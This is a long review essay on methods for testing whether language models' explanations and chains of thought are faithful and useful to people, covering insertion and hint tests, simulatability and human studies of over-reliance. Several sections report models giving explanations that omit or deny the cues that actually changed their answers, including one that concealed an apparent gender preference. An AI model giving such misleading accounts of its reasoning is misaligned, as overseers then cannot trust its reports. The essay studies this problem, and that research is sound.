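The explanations improved when one network wrote the reason first and another predicted the label from that reason alone. In the best version, 64% of the explanations were correct, and label accuracy fell by about two points. Camburu and colleagues took this as better evidence that correct labels had the right reasons behind them. However, the wording of a reason usually reveals the label, and a network given only the explanations recovered 97% of the labels. The first network could therefore have chosen a label on any basis and then written an explanation that revealed it, much as a selector can encode an answer in the words it selects.

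Comparison with the reasons in e-SNLI measures only plausibility, as does comparison with human highlights. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that an answer may have several equally valid justifications, so an accurate account of a model's reasons could still differ from the justification a worker wrote.

### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, test faithfulness without a human answer key. They insert a word into the input and run the model again. If the answer changes, the word evidently influenced it, so the new explanation should mention the word. If the explanation leaves the word out, they count it as unfaithful.

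In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", because the man might not be tall. When "blue" was inserted before "suit" in the hypothesis, the model correctly answered "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

The models were versions of T5, a language model from before ChatGPT, trained on human explanations. For each test example, the researchers tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs as well as words proposed by a second model. In 31% to 59% of examples, depending on the dataset and the type of model, at least one insertion changed the answer but was not mentioned in the explanation. Atanasova and colleagues stress that these figures do not estimate how many explanations are unfaithful. A longer search would probably have found more failures. An inserted word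 may also make the model focus on another part of the sentence, and an explanation that cites that part instead of the inserted word could be accurate. The researchers suspect this is rare but did not investigate it.

Their other test turns the explanation into a new input. One model labelled a pair "neutral" and explained that people talking does not mean they are having a chat. It then answered "entailment" when given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", so its stated reason did not support its original answer. The test found such failures in 8% to 10% of e-SNLI examples. But it relies on explanations that follow fixed sentence patterns, and even on e-SNLI the researchers could build a new input for fewer than half of the examples.

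The insertion test is easier to apply to new models, and researchers still use it. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tries 20 insertions on each example and measures unfaithfulness by the rate of unmentioned insertions.

### Mentioning everything

A model can pass the insertion test by repeating its entire input as its explanation. The explanation will always contain the inserted word, but the reader can't learn from it which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues identified this flaw in 2024 and found a milder version in practice. Llama 2 models wrote long explanations for ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and often repeated large parts of the question. The 70-billion-parameter model failed to mention 24% of influential insertions on ECQA, compared with 29% on e-SNLI, so its ECQA explanations looked slightly better. But they mentioned words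 that had no influence almost as often as words that did.

To fix this, they measured the correlation between how much an insertion shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. For the same model, the correlation was 0.41 on e-SNLI and only 0.08 on ECQA.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, simplified the score so that it works without access to the model's probabilities. Their Phi-CCT (CCT stands for correlational counterfactual test) is the correlation between influence and mention:

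$$\text{Phi-CCT}=\text{corr}(I,M)$$

For each insertion, *I* is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't, and *M* is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose researchers make 100 insertions and get these invented results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Did not change the answer | 30 | 50 | 80 |
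| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The original test uses only the first row. Five of the 20 influential words went unmentioned, a failure rate of 25%. Phi-CCT uses all four counts:

$$\frac{15\times 50-5\times 30}{\sqrt{20\times 80\times 45\times 55}}=\frac{600}{1990}\approx 0.30$$

The correlation is modest because the explanations also mention 30 words that made no difference. Only 15 of the 45 inserted words they mention, or one in three, changed the answer.

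Suppose another model mentions nine words in ten, whether or not they matter. It mentions 18 of the 20 influential words and 72 of the other 80. Its failure rate on the original test is 10%, better than the first model's 25%, but its Phi-CCT is 0. A model that mentions every word has a failure rate of 0%. Its correlation is undefined because *M* never varies, but researchers treat it as 0.

Phi-CCT has its own weakness, in that the score depends on what share of insertions change the answer. The first model mentions 75% of influential words and 37.5% of the rest. At those rates, its score would be 0.38 if half of all insertions were influential. If only 1.4% were, as Siegel and colleagues measured for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on one dataset, its score would be 0.09. When influential words are that rare, the score favours short explanations, which mention fewer words of any kind.

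Rare changes also distort a version of the original test in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026). Its score is 1 minus the fraction of all insertions that produce a failure. The first model would score 0.95, and a model whose answers never changed would score a perfect 1.

To avoid the problem, the 2025 study also asked each model for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each length, it plotted the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential ones. The area under the resulting curve, called F-AUROC, ranges from 0.5 for uninformative mentions to 1, and it doesn't depend on how often insertions change the answer. If the curve had a single point, with 75% of influential words and 37.5% of uninfluential ones mentioned, the area would be 0.69.

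Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families. Larger and more accurate models generally gave more faithful explanations by every measure. But the tasks were ordinary common-sense questions, where a good reason for an answer is often also the model's real reason. Siegel and colleagues caution that explanations might be less faithful when the real reason is one people would disapprove of, such as a bias.

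Even a large model's explanation could miss an influential word. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building" in one premise, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's prediction about whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors changed from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment". Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. To pass the test, the explanation had to mention the building's colour, which most readers would find a bizarre reason. An illogical explanation also passes as long as it contains the right word.

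### Consistency between answer and explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that insertion tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. A model could produce its answers and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree, or use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself. Parcalabescu and Frank regard consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

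Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares what the model draws on when it answers with what it draws on when it explains. It uses Shapley values, which measure an input token's contribution by adding it to many different combinations of the other tokens and averaging the effect on the output. If *φ_j* is the contribution of token *j*, its share is

$$r_j=\frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

The method calculates these shares for the answer and for each token of the explanation, then averages the explanation's shares over its tokens. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two sets of shares. It is 1 when they have the same proportions, about 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when they conflict.

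For the film review, suppose the shares for the answer "positive" are 0.7 for "superb", −0.2 for "thin" and 0.1 for "but". If the shares for the explanation are 0.6, −0.1 and 0.3, CC-SHAP is 0.94. If they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, because the explanation depends mainly on "thin", it is 0.08. (All these shares are invented.)

Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP and earlier tests to 11 models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The scores were low. For explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, and the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the versions without chat training. The scores showed no clear trend with model size, unlike those in the later study of 75 models.

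They acknowledge that CC-SHAP also measures only self-consistency, though they think it comes closer to the model's workings. Its assumption that the shares should match is questionable, because an accurate explanation that "thin" counted against the film but "superb" outweighed it might draw heavily on "thin" just to describe it. The Shapley values are also approximate, and two ways of approximating them disagreed badly in the study by Neely and colleagues.

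The self-consistency argument limits what passing any of these tests can establish. A failure is more informative, because if "blue" changed a model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete, whatever the model's internal processes were.

### Predicting what the model will do next

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. This is called simulatability, and the most optimistic results on self-explanations rely on it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026).

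In one test, a model received a description of, for example, a patient, and was asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. The test then used a second patient from the same dataset who differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Another language model, the predictor, received both descriptions and the first model's answer about the first patient, and predicted the first model's answer about the second. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. Because the second patient came from real data, the test avoided the odd sentences that random insertions produce.

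The score, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

*A* is the predictor's accuracy. If explanations raise it from 70% to 80%, they add 10 of the 30 possible percentage points, so NSG is 33%. A negative NSG means the explanations made predictions worse.

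Every model's explanations helped the five predictors, which were tested on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Average NSG was highest for diabetes diagnosis, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, at 6%. Randomness in the models' answers only partly explains why NSG fell short of 100%. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would have reached 78%, but the measured NSG was 36%.

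Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The explanation concealed what looks like a preference about gender. More often, misleading explanations involved features relevant to the task. On census records, education and occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation, while race, sex and age did not.

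Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one with no information about how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, other models' explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
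| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than those from other models, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is statistically clear, but explanations from other models produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Any capable model that saw the question and the answer could therefore have supplied most of what the predictors learned.

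In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations "questionably faithful." One of their reasons is that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer. The small advantage in the table is evidence against the strongest form of that claim. They also warn that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that fluent explanations make wrong answers more convincing.

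They propose judging explanations partly by what users can do with them. In a hospital, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. She could check each point against the patient's records, so the explanation could be useful even if it misdescribed how the model reached its own view. This is in tension with their insistence that faithfulness is a condition for acting safely. That condition fits other uses better, such as an audit of why a system rejected someone, which has to establish the model's actual process.

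NSG doesn't measure usefulness in this sense, because its predictors are language models, not doctors. It is also an average, and Mayne and colleagues accept that it may not offer enough assurance where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. As with an explanation written afterwards, researchers can ask whether the text accurately describes the model's process. Because the steps come before the answer, they can also ask whether the answer depends on them. Siegel and colleagues call these properties explanatory and causal faithfulness, respectively.

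In 2023 Lanham and colleagues tested causal faithfulness by cutting a model's reasoning short, putting a mistake in it or replacing it with dots, and checking whether the answer changed. Suppose a model reasons that 3! is 1 × 2 × 3 and the researchers change the product to 8. The model should answer 8 if it relies on its reasoning, and if it still answers 6, it has ignored the text. But as Parcalabescu and Frank object, the reasoning only slightly improved accuracy on the tasks tested, so a model could have found the answer from the question alone.

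Turpin and colleagues had used hidden hints the same year to test whether models' explanations were faithful. They added a suggestion such as "the answer is A" to a prompt, or arranged worked examples so that the answer was always A. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Explanations from models such as GPT-3.5 usually gave a made-up justification for A and left out the hint.

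The tests can give contradictory results for weak models. Parcalabescu and Frank found that GPT-2 was 100% faithful on e-SNLI by the hint test and 0% faithful by three of the tampering tests. The model's answers rarely changed, which counts as a pass when the researchers add a hint and as a failure when they damage the reasoning.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the hint test with factual multiple-choice questions on three reasoning models, which are trained to solve problems through long chains of thought. The researchers looked only at cases where a cue had switched the answer, and used another language model to judge whether the reasoning stated that the cue had influenced the answer. Merely repeating the cue did not count. The table gives the share of switched answers for which the reasoning stated this influence.

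| Cue | Qwen (QwQ-32B) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer planted in the model's earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, acknowledged the professor 7% of the time. The reasoning models did clearly better, but they still left out most of the cues more than half the time. When the user replied that the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure, almost no model acknowledged that this had changed its answer. Models changed 1% to 5% of their answers even without a cue, so the true acknowledgement rates may be slightly higher.

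Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from training. Developers rewarded DeepSeek-R1 mainly for correct final answers, whereas they often train ordinary models with a system that scores the whole response for how good it looks. When the researchers had GPT-4o act as such a system, it preferred responses that hid the cue. This evidence is indirect because the researchers had no access to the systems developers actually used.

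Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models justify the same answer to contradictory questions, such as "yes" to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is X smaller than Y?" Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Crude hints mislead newer models less often, which leaves fewer switched answers to examine. Mayne and colleagues call this a vanishing signal, and they quote Anthropic's admission in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how far an overseer can rely on the reasoning to reveal what matters. A chain of thought can be accurate in what it includes and still omit the key factor. By late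 2026, evaluators were also finding that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so evaluators may have no written reasoning to test.

### Training models to disclose what influenced them

A test that produces a score can also be used to train a model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, July 2026) turned Phi-CCT into a reward for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. An explanation received 1 if it mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training made the rewarded ones more likely. Half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the inserted word, or never did, would receive no more than half the rewards.

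The researchers used two types of insertion, random words and biased hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". After training on random words, Phi-CCT on test questions rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The reported scores for training on hints are higher, at 0.66 and 0.61. But the paper gives the same two figures for a different method, so at least one pair may be a copying error. In that method, the models only learned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had influenced them.

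That other method taught the models to detect influences but not to disclose them. When asked to explain an answer, the models often wrote something generic or denied that the word had mattered.

The gains from rewarding explanations carried over to datasets outside the training data, but hardly at all between types of insertion. Llama scored 0.18 on hints after training on random words, but training on hints did not help it with random words. Qwen showed no transfer between the two types in either direction. These evaluations are all insertion tests, so they don't show whether the trained models' explanations would make the models easier to predict or score higher on CC-SHAP. According to the 2025 study of 75 models, a model could learn to score well on insertion tests by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, the kinds of word that researchers insert.

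Cheah and colleagues looked for some forms of cheating and found no sign that the models had begun copying the prompt. But the explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence, which may leave a human overseer with less context.

A more serious problem is that the researchers recorded which insertions were influential before training began. If training changed a model's decisions, it rewarded the model for explaining decisions it no longer made. The researchers acknowledge this but did not measure how much the decisions changed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the old decisions or the new ones. Its scores are hard to compare with earlier ones because it used equal numbers of influential and uninfluential insertions, and the same behavior scores higher on balanced data.

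### Combined scores

Some researchers combine several tests into one number. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, define a trustworthiness score for explanations from their plausibility, *P*, and faithfulness, *F*:

$$\text{LExT}=\frac{P+F}{2}-\frac{(P-F)^2}{2(P+F)}=\frac{2PF}{P+F}$$

LExT is the harmonic mean of plausibility and faithfulness, so it stays low if either is low. On QPain, a set of medical cases about pain treatment, Google's Gemma 7B scored 0.79 for plausibility and 0.23 for faithfulness. The ordinary average of these scores would be 0.51, but LExT is 0.36. The table compares three of the six models tested.

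| Model | QPain: *P* | QPain: *F* | QPain: LExT | PubMedQA: *P* | PubMedQA: *F* | PubMedQA: LExT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Of the six models, Gemma did best on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, but was well behind Llama on QPain. Meditron, a model trained on medical text, came last on both.

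The plausibility scores (*P*) understate the differences in quality between the explanations. Half of *P* is correctness, which measures how closely an explanation matches an expert's. The other half is consistency, calculated as 1 minus the variance of that match over repeated or reworded prompts. The match usually lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is small, and every model scored at least 0.96 for consistency. Meditron therefore got a plausibility of 0.64 on PubMedQA with a correctness of just 0.28.

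The faithfulness half has three parts. The first tests whether an explanation contains the answers to questions that a larger model wrote about it. In the second, the larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the tested model gains points if it changes its answer to match. This could reward a model for agreeing with whatever it reads. In the third, the researchers remove keywords that the tested model itself named as important, and the model should then reply that it doesn't know. This part comes closest to testing what the answer depended on, but Shailya and colleagues note that Meditron benefited from its tendency to reply "Unknown".

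A different choice of parts could therefore change which explanations look faithful. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used a faithfulness measure from LExT and another from a 2024 study to choose which self-explanations to include in prompts as worked examples. The two measures differed substantially in which explanations they rated most faithful. Choosing by faithfulness improved the models' later answers slightly on average, but sometimes made them worse.

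## Whether explanation scores reflect benefit to people

People usually read an explanation for a purpose, such as deciding whether an answer is right. Automatic scores stand in for a direct measurement of an explanation's value, so ranking systems by these scores makes sense only if higher scores go with greater benefit to readers. Schuff, Adel and colleagues checked this in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022, revised 2023) by comparing the scores on a public leaderboard with people's ratings of the same systems.

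### Fifteen systems and 75 raters

The leaderboard is for HotpotQA, a dataset of about 113,000 questions. A system receives a question and passages from ten Wikipedia articles, and must return an answer and the sentences that support it, which serve as its explanation. To answer one question, about the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi, a system needs two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one giving the Kalahari's area.

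HotpotQA ranks systems by joint-F1. For each question, this score multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the chosen sentences, does the same for recall, and combines the two products into an F1 score. On the Ghanzi question, one system gave the right answer but chose only one of the two right sentences, along with an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. Precision and recall were both 1 for its answer and 1/2 for its sentences, so its joint-F1 was 0.5. A reader could not check the answer because the system left out the sentence containing the area. The system would have scored the same 0.5 if it had left out the other sentence instead.

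Schuff and colleagues chose ten real systems, nine of which ranked between 3rd and 65th on the leaderboard. They added five artificial systems built from the dataset's answer key, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences.

They then recruited 75 crowd workers in the United States, five for each system. Each worker saw only one system's responses to 25 questions from a pool of 100. For each question, the workers rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide if it was correct (utility), and whether the explanation helped them understand how the system reached it (consistency). The researchers also timed the workers and, at the end, asked them to rate the system's usability and the mental effort it required.

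The table shows five of the real systems and all the artificial ones.

| System | Joint-F1 | Usability (0–100) | Utility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT | 0.77 | 97.5 | 6.2 |
| AMGN | 0.74 | 86.7 | 5.6 |
| S2G-large | 0.72 | 88.3 | 6.1 |
| HGN | 0.71 | 90.0 | 6.3 |
| GRN | 0.58 | 68.3 | 5.8 |
| *Correct answers, correct sentences* | 1.00 | 83.3 | 6.2 |
| *Correct answers, every sentence* | 0.12 | 85.8 | 5.6 |
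| *Random answers, correct sentences* | 0.02 | 20.8 | 5.4 |
| *Correct answers, random sentences* | 0.00 | 15.8 | 2.4 |
| *Random answers, random sentences* | 0.00 | 23.3 | 2.9 |

### How well the scores matched the ratings

Schuff and colleagues compared the ratings with the leaderboard's 12 scores and three others, using Kendall's τ, which Jain and Wallace had used to compare rankings of words. If two measures put *C* pairs of systems in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, and there are *n* systems, then

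$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The five real systems in the table form ten pairs. Joint-F1 and usability rank seven pairs in the same order and three in the opposite order, so τ is 0.4. Joint-F1 and utility match on five pairs and differ on five, so τ is 0. Across all nine real systems on the leaderboard, τ calculated from the published averages is about 0.56 for usability and −0.17 for utility. In this small group, systems with higher Joint-F1 scores were generally easier to use, but their explanations were no better at helping people judge the answers.

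In the study's own comparison, most correlations between automatic scores and ratings were below 0.5. Joint-F1 correlated moderately with consistency.

The researchers also ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together. The ratings of correctness fell into the same group as the automatic scores for answers, so those scores seem to measure what they should. The ratings of explanations formed a single group with three automatic scores, none of which matched a particular rating. These groupings may not be stable, because the analysis covered 20 measures of only 15 systems. For example, joint precision and joint recall were in the same group as the explanation ratings, but joint-F1, which combines them, was in a different group.

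Seven of the ten real systems got higher usability ratings than the artificial system that returned the exact answer key. Even the artificial system that returned every sentence, about 41 per question, was rated slightly higher than the answer key, although its readers took 75 seconds per question instead of 41 seconds. Schuff and colleagues conclude that HotpotQA is based on assumed needs that these readers didn't have.

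That may be right, but five raters per system is very few. If one rater were replaced by someone a point more generous, the system's average would rise by 0.2. Seven of the nine ranked systems have utility averages between 6.1 and 6.3, so replacing one rater could change their order. Raters also agreed poorly, with kappas of 0.30 for utility, 0.33 for consistency and 0.42 for correctness. Schuff and colleagues reply that they wanted varied opinions, not clean labels. But noisy ratings push correlations towards zero, so the automatic scores may be somewhat better than these correlations suggest.

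Schuff and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found weak correlations. In 2021 Kayser and colleagues compared ten automatic scores with people's ratings of written explanations for questions about images. The best score had an average correlation of 0.29 with the ratings. The same year, Clinciu and colleagues tested 11 scores on explanations of a type of statistical model, and the best reached 0.39. People's ratings of clarity and informativeness in that study had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, which suggests that noisy ratings weren't the main problem.

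### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a problem of this kind in British monetary policy in 1975. A score may reflect quality well when developers aren't trying to raise it, but once they try, they find ways to raise it that don't improve quality. For instance, HotpotQA's answer key has an average of 2.4 sentences per question, so a system scores better by returning two or three sentences even if readers would like more context.

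Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect by calculating τ between joint-F1 and the ratings for systems submitted within 12 months of each other, moving this window across about three years of submissions. The correlations were moderately positive at first, then fell and were sometimes negative. Schuff and colleagues conclude that Goodhart's law affects current leaderboards.

The evidence for this is weak. Ten systems spread over three years leave an average of three or four in each window. Four systems form only six pairs, so reversing one pair changes τ by 0.33. The correlation could also fall without anyone exploiting the score, because the systems near the top become more alike as a leaderboard matures, and five raters can't reliably order systems that barely differ. To check this, one could test whether the ratings' correlation with a score that no one was competing on, such as explanation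 length, fell as well.

The law is still a reasonable concern. Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer could raise deletion scores to near their maximum without changing any explanations. The HotpotQA data don't show whether developers had done anything similar, even unintentionally.

### What people prefer and what helps them

Even a score that matched people's ratings perfectly might not measure whether explanations benefit people. Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, argued that researchers should evaluate an explanation by how well it serves its purpose, such as debugging a model, spotting its mistakes or building trust in its advice. He left open whether readers' ratings reliably measure this.

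Later experiments suggest that explanation scores often don't reflect benefit to people. Schuff and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people used two decision-support systems. They rated one as more helpful and trusted it more, but made significantly better decisions with the other. A 2021 follow-up tested "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them decide first. It found a trade-off between how much people liked a system and how well they performed with it. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), such designs may reduce over-reliance but demand more effort. A developer who chose between designs by user ratings could therefore pick the one that helps less.

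Simulatability tests measure performance more directly when people rather than language models make the predictions. One group studies a model's behaviour with explanations and another without, and researchers compare how well the groups predict the model's output for new inputs. In some versions, participants also see an explanation of each new case, which makes the result harder to interpret because the explanation may reveal the output.

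Hase and Bansal ran tests of this kind in 2020 with five explanation methods, including LIME, on text and tables of data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases, and participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) cites another 2020 experiment, in which highlights on images improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

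### Scoring explanations by the faults they expose

For a developer, finding a fault is a clear measure of an explanation's success. At the first TrustNLP workshop, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, proposed a benchmark of models with known faults. They drew on four kinds of experiment from earlier research:

- People see a faulty model's predictions and explanations, and researchers record whether they identify the fault and whether they would trust the model.
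- People choose between a faulty model and a sound one that does about equally well on the usual test.
- People suggest repairs, such as words the model should ignore, and researchers measure how much the repaired model improves.
- Researchers corrupt some training examples, for instance by reversing 10% of the labels, and count how many of these the explanations help people find.

All four need a model with a fault that the researchers know about. They can plant one through the training data, as Bastings and colleagues later did with made-up tokens. Idahl and colleagues call such a planted pattern a decoy, *d*, and describe it by its coverage, the share of texts that contain it, and its productivity, the largest share of those texts that have the same label:

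$$c_d=\frac{|X^d|}{|X|},\qquad p_d=\max_{c}\frac{|\{x\in X^d: y=c\}|}{|X^d|}$$

Here *X* is the dataset, *X^d* is the set of texts that contain the decoy, and *y* is a text's label.

An earlier study had inserted the word "text" into positive film-review sentences and "video" into negative ones. This made the sentences ungrammatical, so people could spot the decoy without any explanation. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative sentence containing "movie". The remaining sentences read naturally, but "movie" appeared only in positive ones, giving it a productivity of 1. A BERT model trained on this data correctly classified only 47.5% of test sentences containing "movie", about the same as guessing, although the decoy affected less than 3.3% of the data.

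The low coverage makes the fault hard to find. Even at 3.3%, a developer who reads explanations of 20 randomly chosen sentences has about a 49% chance of seeing one that contains "movie" (1 − 0.967²⁰). For a 95% chance, she would need to read about 90. Earlier experiments mostly avoided this problem by showing people only affected examples, but a developer looking for an unknown fault can't pick those out in advance. Idahl and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to measure how quickly people find a fault as well as whether they find it, though they did not test this with participants.

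*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports that in some settings, highlights for inputs unlike a model's training data looked similar to highlights from a model trained on that kind of input. A developer who relied on the highlights' appearance could miss that an input was unlike anything the model was trained on.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats debugging as a decision problem. The developer has the test inputs, the model's predictions and perhaps explanations. Her action is to produce a repaired model, and her payoff is that model's accuracy on the test data. If explanations raised the repaired model's accuracy from 80% to 84%, they would be worth four percentage points for this task. The same explanations might be worth nothing to a patient, who can't repair the model.

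### When explanations make wrong answers more convincing

Mehrotra and colleagues trace research on over-reliance on computers back to the 1980s, when studies found that people followed computer advice that was clearly wrong. Language models add fluent reasons to their advice, and several recent experiments have tested whether these reasons help people notice mistakes.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The participants saw answers that supposedly came from an assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with 2024 chatbots, made half of them wrong, and varied whether each answer came with an explanation or links to sources.

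| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with many wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers, though the rise of 4.6 points for wrong answers is less certain because its margin of error is about six points. But explanations didn't help people reject wrong answers, whereas sources did, even though people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time.

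Ratings would not have revealed this, because participants scored the justification for an answer almost the same when the explained answer was correct (5.52 out of 7) as when it was wrong (5.51). Explanations also made participants much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Some explanations of wrong answers were self-contradictory, for instance giving population figures that put less than half of South America's people in Brazil. Participants relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations.

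*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used harder problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Its 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25.

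| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | All judgements correct | Found explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of its reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |

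"Helpful" here means that the explanation helped a participant understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest on this measure, but a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote it afterwards. DeepSeek-R1's actual reasoning scored lowest, although participants who saw it judged the answers slightly better.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. People who saw the model's reasoning accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw just the answer. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8 points. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. The 7.3-point advantage of seeing both sides is promising but needs to be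 tested in a larger study.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined in *Critical or Compliant?* whether people notice faults in a model's reasoning. They showed 800 people one case each, with a picture, a short text, and a model's moral verdict and reasoning. In some cases the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of cases with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of cases with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound cases.

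People trusted the model less when its reasoning contained an error, but their trust correlated much more strongly with whether they agreed with its verdict (0.82). Confident wording such as "clearly" made people less likely to report errors but did not change their trust. The study probably overstates how carefully people read in ordinary use, because every participant had to say whether the reasoning contained an error before being asked about trust.

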